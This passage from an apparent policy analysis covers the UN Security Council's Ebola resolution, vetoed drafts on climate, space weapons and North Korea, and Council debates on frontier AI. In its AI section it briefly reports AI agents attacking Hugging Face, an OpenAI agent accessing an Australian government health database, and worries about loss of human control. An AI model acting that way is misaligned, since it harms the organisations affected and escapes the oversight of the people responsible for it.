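Two months later, UNMEER's head, Anthony Banbury, told the Council that in its first 30 days the mission had tried to do planning and deployment that normally take a UN mission several months, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2014). The mission was operating in the three worst-hit countries, and Ban had just told it to set up in Mali, where the virus had recently arrived. UNMEER's tasks included organising safe burials, treating patients and tracing their contacts, but UN agencies and charities did most of the work.

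Banbury reported that the response had reached 55 per cent of its target for isolating patients and 87 per cent of its target for safe burials. He warned that these figures overstated progress because they covered only known cases. They also come from the mission's own head, so they are weak evidence of how much UNMEER added to what governments and charities would have done without it.

### Money, troops and closed borders

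The Council's appeal drew a large but incomplete response. The United States was already sending 3,000 troops and planned to set up training centres. Britain was paying for hundreds of hospital beds in Sierra Leone and the staff to run them, and France concentrated on Guinea. Cuba was sending a medical brigade, Malaysia was sending 20.9 million rubber gloves, and the European Union had pledged about 150 million euros.

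Before the vote, the UN had estimated the most urgent needs at almost 1 billion dollars. By 21 November it had received the 100 million dollars it initially wanted for a special trust fund. But it now estimated that its agencies would need 1.5 billion dollars through March 2015, and it was more than 600 million dollars short. Nabarro also said the UN needed more skilled health workers, especially for remote districts.

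The appeal to reopen borders was much less successful. Power told the Council that the first reaction, sealing off the affected countries, had been counterproductive. Other speakers explained that closed borders and cancelled flights made it harder to bring in doctors and supplies, raised food prices and cut off trade. Ghana let the UN fly staff and supplies through Accra, and Morocco's national airline kept flying to all three countries. Two months after the vote, however, Burci and Quirin described compliance with WHO's advice as uneven, especially on border closures and commercial flights.

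In 2015, a panel of outside experts reviewing WHO's response found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended and that significantly interfered with travel. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare, in a 2017 paper in WHO's *Bulletin*, counted 58 countries that had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. The totals differ partly because the two counts used different definitions of a breach. Neither directly measures the resolution's effect, since some of these states had acted before the Council adopted it.

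Some states restricted travel after Resolution 2177 was adopted. Australia had voted for the resolution, and its ambassador told the meeting that blanket travel restrictions were having a "paradoxical effect" because they kept out medical staff and supplies. In late October, his government stopped processing visa applications from the affected countries. A few weeks later, Australia chaired the Council's next Ebola meeting. The episode suggests that an appeal from the Council has little influence on a government whose voters are frightened, even if that government helped to adopt it.

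### How much was due to the resolution

The outbreak slowed after the vote. Almost 5,000 people caught the virus in September, Banbury said, but by 21 November the number of new cases each week was stable or falling, and the worst forecasts had not come true. The improvement was clearest in Liberia, but cases were still rising in parts of all three countries. By mid-January 2015, WHO had recorded 21,724 infections and 8,641 deaths. It declared Liberia free of Ebola on 9 May 2015.

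The order of events makes it difficult to credit the resolution with the largest contributions. Governments had already announced the American deployment and the British package when the Council met, and Chan and Ban welcomed both in their speeches. Earlier in September the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had asked states to send military help against the disease, which it had never done before. Ban's letters show that he had decided to set up UNMEER before the Council and the General Assembly voted, although Banbury later told the Council that Ban had set it up "following" the votes.

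The troop deployment and the resolution were related, since the United States was behind both. Governments often save announcements for big meetings, and the Council's meeting gave dozens of them a reason to offer help. Switzerland, Sweden, New Zealand and others told the Council that they were considering or preparing further help. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, Pavone's commentary for the European Society of International Law, calls the Council's role in the Ebola crisis legally symbolic but crucial for coordination, extra funding and momentum. The claim about momentum is plausible, but the claim about coordination is harder to accept because the Secretary-General set up the mission that did the coordinating.

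Officials in charge of the UN response gave most of the credit to others. Nabarro said the primary credit for progress belonged to communities that had given up generations-old traditions, above all by burying the dead safely and limiting physical contact. Banbury said the UN took "absolutely no credit" for what communities had done, though he claimed some for the wider response by governments, charities and the UN. Their emphasis on local people is more convincing because both men had reasons to praise the Council, which was listening to them and whose support they needed.

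Nigeria and Senegal, two neighbouring countries, responded effectively to Ebola without the resolution. When infected travellers arrived, both governments acted at once, with help from WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Médecins Sans Frontières. On 18 September, Chan told the Council that both countries had already stabilised the situation. Senegal had a single patient, who recovered.

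The pattern of foreign help is also inconclusive. Banbury said that Guinea was struggling partly because it had received less attention and fewer resources than its neighbours, which suggests that outside help mattered, but he also blamed scattered communities and poor security. Sierra Leone had strong British support, yet it still had what Nabarro called hot spots in the west, and by January it had recorded more cases than any other country. The resolution probably brought in some money and staff sooner than they would otherwise have come, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

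### HIV/AIDS before, Congo and COVID-19 after

The Council had approached health problems cautiously. It first debated one in January 2000, when the United States organised a meeting on AIDS in Africa. Some scholars thought this was outside its mandate. Six months later, in Resolution 1308, the Council focused on the possible effects of HIV/AIDS on peacekeepers' health and linked their training to preventing its spread. Burci and Quirin say the Council "shied away" from calling the disease itself a threat. In 2011 it went a little further in Resolution 1983 by describing how HIV and armed conflict make each other worse, but most of its requests still concerned UN missions and peacebuilding.

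After 2014 the Council became more cautious again. Resolution 2439 of 2018 dealt with an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were attacking health workers. The Council called on the armed groups to stop fighting and recalled an earlier finding that the situation in the country was a threat to peace, but it did not describe the outbreak itself that way.

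| Resolution | Disease | What the Council said about peace | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000) | HIV/AIDS | No threat finding | Protect peacekeepers' health |
| 1983 (2011) | HIV/AIDS | Recalled its responsibility for peace and security | Include HIV prevention in UN missions |
| 2177 (2014) | Ebola, West Africa | The outbreak's extent is a threat | Send aid and lift travel restrictions |
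| 2439 (2018) | Ebola, Congo | The situation in Congo is a threat | Armed groups should stop fighting |
| 2532 (2020) | COVID-19 | The pandemic is "likely to endanger" peace and security | Ceasefires in armed conflicts |

Pobjie observes that the Council treated the disease itself as the danger in Resolution 2177, while in 2018 and 2020 it was mainly concerned with the effects of disease in places already at war. She regards 2177 as the high point of a trend towards a broader idea of security, and the 2020 COVID-19 resolution as a partial retreat from it. That resolution was adopted only after months of argument between China and the United States. A second COVID-19 resolution, in February 2021, again concentrated on conflict zones and asked for access to vaccines there. In a companion commentary for ESIL, Pedro Villarreal also finds that the Council has not moved steadily towards treating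 health as a matter of security.

The Council stood by its finding while the West African outbreak lasted. On 21 November 2014 it repeated in a presidential statement that Ebola was a threat to international peace and security, as Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2014/24* (2014) notes. It did not make any of its requests binding, although by then many states were clearly not following the advice on travel.

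### Health policy in the language of security

Public health scholars have long warned against "securitisation", the practice of presenting a problem as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. They worry that governments will deploy soldiers and impose quarantines when they need nurses, and that diplomats with little medical knowledge will make decisions that doctors should make. Pobjie reviews this literature and quotes a warning about "draconian emergency responses" that can be ineffective, counterproductive or unjust.

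The choice of diseases can also look arbitrary. By 2011 HIV/AIDS had killed more than 25 million people, and the Council had not explicitly called it a threat to international peace and security. The Council gave Ebola that label after about 2,500 deaths. Defenders can answer that Ebola was spreading very fast, had begun to overwhelm three fragile states and could still be contained, so a few weeks' delay mattered more. But the difference in treatment also depended on which governments were paying attention and whether the permanent members agreed.

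Pavone makes the related complaint that the Council cared more about riots and collapsing governments than about the sick. The preamble gives this some support, since it justifies the finding of a threat by the danger of unrest. But most of the operative paragraphs are about diagnosis, treatment, medical staff and public information.

The best reply to the critics is that in 2014 the Council used the language of security to oppose the kind of response they fear. It asked states to end blanket travel restrictions, recognised WHO's "central role" and told governments to follow WHO's advice. The soldiers who went to West Africa brought logistics and training, which the health agencies badly needed. In a separate piece a month after his article with Quirin, Gian Luca Burci argued that calling an epidemic a security threat can attract political commitment and money, and make it easier to use military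 transport and organisation. Burci and Quirin considered the response proportionate, with WHO handling the technical side and the UN the wider crisis.

That division of work depended on the Council choosing to respect it. The Charter does not oblige the Council to consult WHO before declaring an outbreak a threat, or to follow WHO's advice afterwards. Villarreal argues that the Council needs medical expertise if its measures are to work. The Council had called WHO's role in the Ebola response central, but its first COVID-19 resolution, six years later, did not mention WHO.

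## Drafts the veto blocked or weakened, 2020 to 2024

### The COVID-19 ceasefire

The Security Council left WHO out of its first COVID-19 resolution, Resolution 2532, because the United States refused to have the organisation named. For weeks, China refused to accept a text that did not mention WHO. Their dispute delayed the resolution by about three months, although every Council member supported its main purpose.

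On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global ceasefire so that the world could concentrate on the pandemic. Armed groups in several countries committed to ceasefires, according to Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020). France began talks among the permanent members on a resolution backing the appeal, and Tunisia drafted another with the ten elected members. In May diplomats said that all fifteen Council members agreed on the ceasefire, NBC New York reported.

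The permanent members first argued about the name and origin of the virus, which the United States wanted to link explicitly to China. France persuaded the United States and China to accept "COVID-19". France also exempted counter-terrorism operations from the ceasefire, which meant Russia and the United States could keep attacking groups such as the Islamic State. Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) explains that this exemption made the text acceptable to both countries.

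On 14 April, President Donald Trump suspended US funding for WHO over its handling of the pandemic. American diplomats now opposed any mention of the organisation, and offered to drop all their other changes, including language on "transparency" that seemed directed at China. France and Tunisia drafted a compromise that replaced WHO's name with "specialized health agencies". On 7 May they put it under the silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless a member objects by a deadline, and the United States objected. Estonia and Germany suggested a shorter resolution about the ceasefire alone, but other members showed little interest.

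The solution, in late June, was for the Council to state that it had "considered" a General Assembly resolution of 2 April, which acknowledged WHO's "crucial role". The United States agreed to this, and then China did. On 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal, all fifteen members voted in favour.

Nobody had cast a veto, and naming WHO would have given it no powers. The two governments were arguing about who was to blame for the pandemic. The delay still did damage. Pobjie thinks it "vastly diminished" the resolution's practical and symbolic effect, and an article published by the policy institute CIRSD calls the ceasefire a victim of bickering between the two powers. Nobody knows how many of the early truces a prompt resolution would have saved.

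### Climate change and the wrong forum

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger asked the Council to adopt its first general resolution on climate change and security. Their draft asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years, for training for peacekeepers, and for more attention to climate risks in the UN's conflict prevention (UN Security Council, 2021). It uses the word "decides" only once, to keep the subject on the agenda, and would have imposed no duty on any state. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII, but the draft does not mention that chapter.

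On 13 December, twelve members voted for the draft, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto. The draft had 113 sponsors, almost as many as the Ebola resolution.

The opponents mainly argued that the Council was the wrong place to address climate change. According to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021), China, India and Russia had sent the other members nearly identical letters in which they argued that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns", and that the subject belonged to the UN's climate convention, which has 197 parties. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, had told journalists that trying to bring in a mechanism such as Chapter VII "might be very dangerous".

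According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the approach "a ticking time bomb" because every country is affected by climate change, so anyone who wanted to put a disliked government on the Council's agenda would have a pretext. India argued that rich countries had not delivered the climate finance they had promised, and that moving the subject to the Council would let a few states, including some of the largest historical emitters, make decisions without most of the developing world.

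India had made a similar complaint about Resolution 1540. It is a serious complaint about the Council, but it fits this draft poorly. Ireland and Niger had named the climate convention and the Paris Agreement in the preamble as the primary forums for negotiating the response to climate change, and they did not ask anyone to cut emissions. Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on the coronavirus when WHO already existed to deal with it.

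China's speech further weakened the argument that the Council was the wrong forum. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against treating climate change as a security issue, then proposed that the Council use its "unique authority" to monitor whether developed countries kept their climate commitments. A government that thought the Council should stay out of climate policy would be unlikely to propose this, though the proposal may have been rhetorical. Zhang seems to have objected mainly to which countries the Council would supervise.

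Kenya, which voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, pointed out the sponsors' own inconsistency. Its ambassador said that some of the draft's strongest supporters had helped to reverse earlier climate commitments at the Glasgow conference a month before, and wondered what they hoped to achieve in New York that they could not have promised in Glasgow. France did not co-sponsor the draft either. According to the International Crisis Group, it feared that a Russian veto would set back the whole discussion.

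Russia stood to lose its argument that the Council had no general role on climate. As a large exporter of oil and gas, it also has an obvious interest in keeping climate policy away from a body that can issue orders, though nothing in the draft affected its exports. Russia was willing to discuss climate for one region, and together with China and India it proposed a resolution on the Sahel that included climate among other causes of instability. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the vetoed draft's main purpose was symbolic and that the veto was predictable.

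The United States supported the 2021 draft under President Joe Biden, but a year earlier, under Donald Trump, it had helped to stop a similar one. Germany had prepared that earlier text with nine other members but never put it to a vote because China, Russia and the United States strongly opposed it. According to the Indian news site The Wire, the Trump administration was the most vigorous opponent.

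### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing the means to attack satellites with nuclear weapons. President Vladimir Putin called the accusation "unfounded". The United States and Japan then drafted a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space. Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) traces the draft's history.

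The core of the American and Japanese draft repeated an existing rule. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all five permanent members have joined, forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The treaty's ban does not mention developing such weapons, but the draft also called on states not to develop any specifically designed for orbit. If the American accusation was correct, Russia was already developing one.

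Russia and China wanted the Council to call for measures against all weapons in space, and for negotiations on a binding treaty. The sponsors offered a paragraph on the need for further measures, including binding ones, but this did not satisfy Russia and China, who proposed an amendment. On 24 April the amendment received seven votes for and seven against, with Switzerland abstaining, two short of the nine it needed. Thirteen members then voted for the draft itself, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

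Nebenzia gave his reasons at the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024). He said that the ban was already 57 years old and that the sponsors, by singling out weapons of mass destruction, were hiding their lack of interest in banning other weapons. He compared this to putting a roof on a house before building the walls. China had no objection to the passages on the 1967 treaty but thought the draft incomplete and preferred specialised bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a government that followed the rule would refuse to reaffirm it: "What could they possibly be hiding?" The next day, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, repeated the allegation about the satellite, the Arms Control Association reported.

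Russia's own draft, put forward in May, complicates her argument. The text that the UN Security Council (2024) circulated contains both the treaty rule and the appeal not to develop weapons of mass destruction for orbit. Russia had added its call for measures against all other weapons. The draft failed by seven votes to seven with one abstention, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*.

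It seems likely that Russia could sponsor the clause about development safely because it knew the full package would fail. The same seven members had opposed the same addition in the April vote, four weeks earlier. A less likely explanation is that Russia had never minded the clause.

The May vote also showed that states other than Russia were protecting their freedom of action. The United States had argued in 2018 that nobody could define a space weapon without restricting civil and commercial satellites, many of which also have military uses, and that nobody could verify a ban. Japan added in April that the treaty Russia and China had long proposed would not cover ground-launched missiles, such as the one Russia tested in 2021.

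### The panel on North Korea

Four weeks before the outer-space vote, Russia used its veto to end the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Council had set up the eight-member panel in 2009 to help its North Korea sanctions committee, as Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. The panel analysed how states were carrying out the sanctions and needed a new mandate every year. The United States drafted the 2024 renewal. Members postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March for more talks, which produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2024). Thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

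Russia said that the panel concentrated on "trivial matters" out of proportion to the problems of the Korean peninsula. The timing suggests another motive, since the panel had said only weeks before the veto that it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigations (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*). All five oppose Russia in this dispute, but their explanation, unlike Russia's, accounts for the date of the veto.

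The sanctions themselves stayed in force, as the Associated Press (2024) noted. They had no expiry date, so Russia would have needed a new resolution to lift them, and the United States could have vetoed it. The panel's mandate would expire unless renewed, so Russia could end the panel by voting against renewal. The sanctions on Mali also had an expiry date, and they ended after Russia vetoed their renewal in August 2023.

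A veto could end the 1540 Committee in the same way when its mandate next expires. Drafters could prevent this by giving a monitoring body no end date, if the resolution could still pass.

### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022, Resolution 76/262, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), has required the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The member that cast the veto may speak first. The Assembly also invites the Security Council to send a report beforehand, but the Council doesn't have to.

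The veto keeps its full legal effect. The Assembly debated the end of the North Korea panel on 11 April 2024 and the outer-space veto on 6 May, and neither debate revived the vetoed draft. Permanent members used the veto on twenty occasions between the introduction of the new rule and the end of August 2026, according to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, since updated). Fourteen led to debates under the rule, none of which produced a resolution. The other six went to emergency special sessions, and the Assembly passed resolutions in some of these, but those are only recommendations.

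Russia cast or joined twelve of the twenty vetoes and the United States cast eight, so the prospect of a debate has not stopped either country from using the veto. It may have discouraged a few other vetoes, but there is no way to count vetoes that were never cast.

The rule also doesn't cover obstruction outside a vote. It would not have applied to the months of argument over WHO, or to the German climate draft that three permanent members stopped in 2020. It also doesn't apply when a member blocks an expert's trip in the 1540 Committee. A government that wants to avoid explaining itself to the Assembly therefore has a reason to object early and in private.

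### When the permanent members agree

A common-sense explanation of this record is that the Council makes general rules when they place little burden on any permanent member, and stalls when a draft affects a permanent member's own programme, its rival or the forum it prefers.

| Text | Direct cost to a permanent member | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Controls on its industries, none on its arsenal | Adopted unanimously |
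| Resolution 2177 (2014) | None | Adopted unanimously |
| Resolution 2532 (2020) | None from the ceasefire; naming WHO touched a rivalry | Adopted unanimously after 100 days |
| Climate draft (2021) | None | Vetoed by Russia |
| North Korea panel (2024) | Scrutiny of Russia's reported arms dealings | Vetoed by Russia |
| Outer-space draft (2024) | Pressure on an alleged Russian programme | Vetoed by Russia |

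The climate draft fits this explanation poorly. It would have placed no direct burden on Russia, so the explanation works only if a preference for another forum counts as a burden. But almost every subject has another forum. The Council acted on chemical weapons although a specialised agency existed, and on Ebola although WHO existed, and both times it included a clause respecting the other body's role. Ireland and Niger offered such a clause too, but Russia still vetoed their draft. If any failure can be attributed afterwards to a preference for another forum, the explanation predicts very little.

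Russia had earlier voted for the sanctions on North Korea, which CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) calls the most robust sanctions regime in history. They restricted Russia's own dealings with a neighbour, but a nuclear-armed North Korea presumably worried it more. Permanent members will therefore accept some restrictions on themselves when they fear a danger enough. Fear of terrorism was also high when the Council adopted Resolution 1540, so the unanimous vote can't show that members supported it only because of how little it restricted them.

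The permanent members' positions can change within a few years. Russia's interests shifted with the war in Ukraine, and American climate policy shifted with an election. Even if all five members accept a rule, one of them may oppose it by the time its monitoring body needs renewing.

Elected members' votes matter as well. Russia's amendment and its May draft on space weapons both failed for lack of nine votes, so no Western veto was needed. The permanent members' interests alone don't explain those failures.

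There are also few cases. Of the twenty vetoes since April 2022, only the one on outer space concerned a rule for all states. The rest dealt with particular countries and conflicts, or with Palestinian membership of the UN. General rules may seldom provoke a veto, but governments also withdraw drafts they expect to lose, as Germany did.

The explanation is still useful if one estimates a draft's burdens before the vote. For AI, that would mean looking at what the permanent members are building as well as what they have said. Even then, it gives only rough guidance. Russia's climate veto was easy to foresee from its public statements, even though the draft placed no burden on it. The outer-space draft concerned an alleged Russian weapon, yet on the eve of the vote Security Council Report still could not tell whether Russia or China would vote no.

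## What Council members have said about AI, 2023 to 2026

Speeches are almost the only evidence of how governments would vote on a Security Council resolution about frontier AI. They are weaker evidence than votes, because a speech has few consequences for a government and may be aimed at voters or companies at home. But they show which objections a government is willing to make in public.

### Three meetings and a joint statement

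The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the member holding it can choose a subject for a prominent meeting. Britain used its presidency to hold the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States used its own to hold the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members also discussed AI at Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings that any member can host outside the official agenda. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one in December 2023 that covered hate speech.

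At the July 2023 meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI to the printing press and warned of its effect on hate speech and disinformation. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records delegates' calls for ethical and responsible governance. The record of the UN Security Council's December 2024 meeting lists AI under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a general heading used for many subjects. AI has no agenda item of its own, so the Council returns to it only when a member raises it. Neither meeting led to a resolution.

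South Korea made AI the main event of its presidency in September 2025. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, was to chair an open debate, with Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi as briefers, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The recording in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows that the debate on 24 September lasted three hours. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members worried about military misuse and digital inequality but disagreed on whether governance should be central or left to national frameworks.

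The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Nine months earlier, under President Joe Biden, the United States had convened a Council meeting on AI.

The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI standards. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this to two documents from July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the administration complained that many international governance efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing Chinese influence. In an executive order on exports, it sought to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world. A Council resolution would compete with that strategy even if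 its technical content matched American practice, because other governments would have a say in it.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security with France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that the statement recognised both AI's potential and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly. The statement does not commit the other eleven members, unlike a presidential statement, which speaks for the whole Council and needs all fifteen to agree. France was the only permanent member to sign, and it will be the only signatory left on the Council when Denmark and Greece finish their terms at the end of 2026.

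### France's case for the Council

The meeting of 23 September 2026 was narrower than the earlier ones. France convened it to discuss the risks of the most capable models, including the loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France justified bringing the safety of commercial software to the Council by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

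This argument is fairly safe for biology and chemistry. In Resolution 1540 the Council had already called the spread of biological and chemical weapons a threat to international peace and security, and a technology that teaches people to make them is plausibly part of the same problem. The argument works less well for loss of control, the subject that made the meeting new, because an AI system could escape its developer's control without having taught anyone to make a weapon.

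The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age, and said that the international community must now regulate AI as it had regulated the atom (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press, 2026). Governments regulated nuclear energy mainly through an agency and a treaty that they chose to join, so his atomic comparison supports negotiating common rules more than having the Council impose them.

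Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI the most important global security issue and said that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Council, not only for economic or technology ministries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). His argument gives foreign ministers a reason to pay attention, but it does not settle what the Council may lawfully order.

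### What the four briefers asked for

| Briefer | On incidents | On controlling the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licensing of frontier AI; agreements that promote AI made safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast and accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
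| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to evaluate models and verify commitments; common safety tests |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the logs of what an AI agent did | Wider use of open-source tools |

All four wanted better information about incidents. That makes reporting the most promising subject for an agreement, although the proposals differ on who would receive the reports. Xinhua reported that Altman wanted channels connecting governments with critical infrastructure operators and technical experts. Delangue wanted the global community to be able to study the logs. A government that regards an incident as a military secret could accept Altman's proposal much more easily than Delangue's.

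Of the four, Bengio asked for the strongest control, a licensing system in which a public authority could refuse a developer permission to go ahead with a frontier model. Altman similarly said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and safely contain them, but without licensing, a company could judge that evidence itself. According to Reuters, Altman also told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

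Bengio also disputed the companies' frequent claim that the race between developers keeps any of them from slowing down alone. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc, who reported from the chamber. Amodei, who spoke later, promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each technology it releases safe. The usual argument for rules that bind everyone is that such a promise covers only one company, and only for as long as its management keeps it.

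Bengio acknowledged that many people take the companies' warnings for a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. AI agents had attacked Delangue's company two months earlier. He concluded from the attack that more openness was needed, and he warned against frightening, science-fiction accounts of AI. More openness would also suit his company, which hosts open models.

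Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons was the most limited request, and he meant it as a first step. Biological weapons are a sensible place to start because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans them for its members, Resolution 1540 requires all states to ban them for non-state actors, and nobody would have to give up an activity they openly defend. His second proposal, which would let states assess what frontier models can do and check whether others keep their promises, is more difficult. A government or outside body would need access to the models, most of which belong to American and Chinese companies.

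### Where the five permanent members stand

The United States gave the clearest refusal. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the meeting that dialogue on AI, in the Council or anywhere else, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that worries about control justified neither a halt in AI development nor new international bodies to restrain it, and he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. The day before, Borenstein and Peltz reported, President Donald Trump had praised AI as "superintelligence" and said that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology as the country tries to win the race with China.

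Kratsios's wording was slightly milder in 2026 than in 2025. He objected to where dialogue might lead, not to dialogue itself, and he left room for arrangements between governments that create no institution above them. But no American diplomat was likely to offer more a day after the president's remarks.

China took the opposite position on governance, which The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised as a call for shared global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked states to cooperate and to give development and security equal weight, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). But supporting global governance does not commit China to Council orders. It had also called for international action on climate change but would not vote for a Council resolution on the subject. Given its emphasis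 on development, China is also unlikely to accept safety rules that would help other countries deny it technology.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks requires, above all, human control over what AI does. But he wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A consensus rule would give Russia, like every other state, the equivalent of a veto in every forum. An intergovernmental format would presumably also limit the role of companies, three of which had just briefed the Council. Russia has taken a similar position in the 1540 Committee, where it accepts the national duties but opposes international supervision of them.

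Britain and France both want common rules. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said AI companies were right to warn that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. 尚 and 谭 also report his argument that countries will gain AI's full benefits only once regulation is in place, which is almost the reverse of the American view. France's Barrot wanted capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen supervision and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

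Neither minister is reported to have proposed that the Council order states to regulate developers. Miliband said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a single set of global standards. The two permanent members most in favour of regulation thus argued for it in the Council but looked mainly to other forums to set the rules.

### The American–Chinese arrangement on incidents

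Chinese President Xi Jinping travelled to Washington for a state visit on the day of the Council meeting. Shortly before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries had discussed a potential "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of three levels at which AI governance was moving, along with coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal processes.

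Notification is a modest commitment. One government tells the other that something has gone wrong, so that the other does not mistake an accident for an attack. This does not by itself require either country to license a developer, test a model or admit inspectors. An administration that rejects global governance could consider it, probably because each government would keep control over its own companies and neither would answer to an international body.

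The two countries also host most of the leading developers, so a working arrangement between them could matter more than a resolution that nearly two hundred states carry out unevenly. But the arrangement would depend heavily on what counts as an incident. If each government judges for itself whether its national security or the other's is affected, it can decide that an embarrassing failure does not qualify. Bengio asked for a common definition to address this problem.

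A deal between two countries also gives other countries no right to a warning. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Under a deal only between the United States and China, Australia would have to rely on the company or its alliance with Washington to learn of such an incident. Amodei's version of notification, for incidents significant to global security, would at least have been open to other states.

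### The November debate and a new expert group

On 24 November, Latvia's president chaired an open debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, the title given in *TIEŠRAIDE* (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, 2026), a notice from the president's office. Frontier AI was only one of its subjects. Guterres spoke about the control of advanced systems, battlefield targeting, falsehoods that make peace talks harder, and competition for energy and minerals.

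Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and eventually a multilateral framework for managing them, with independent oversight. He said that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, and that the countries with the greatest capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. He named a narrower duty for the Council itself, which was to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace and security. He pointed to other UN bodies to build cooperation on the rest.

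Binding rules had proved hard to negotiate the week before, even on a more familiar subject. In Geneva, around 100 countries had pushed unsuccessfully for talks on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, according to Global Issues. Their failure is relevant to Russia's preference for consensus because they make up more than half of the UN's members.

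A new informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security had met for the first time on 18 November. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists a lack of structured access to technical expertise on AI among the gaps in the Council's work, and regular meetings of this group could partly fill it. An informal group cannot impose obligations on states, but it does not need the agreement that a formal committee would. Because the permanent members do not agree even on a new agenda item, the same paper recommends recurring briefings and the use of existing bodies. It also suggests that AI tools for conflict prevention and peacekeeping may be a less contested starting point. The Council had held an informal dialogue on such uses on 2 September.

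The paper also argues that the debates may slowly create law. Customary international law comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires, and repeated calls for "meaningful human control" could contribute to it. This may happen for weapons, but the argument is weaker for frontier AI, because a speaker who calls for a rule tends to concede that none exists yet, and the leading AI power has used the same debates to reject global rules.

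### Other places to make rules

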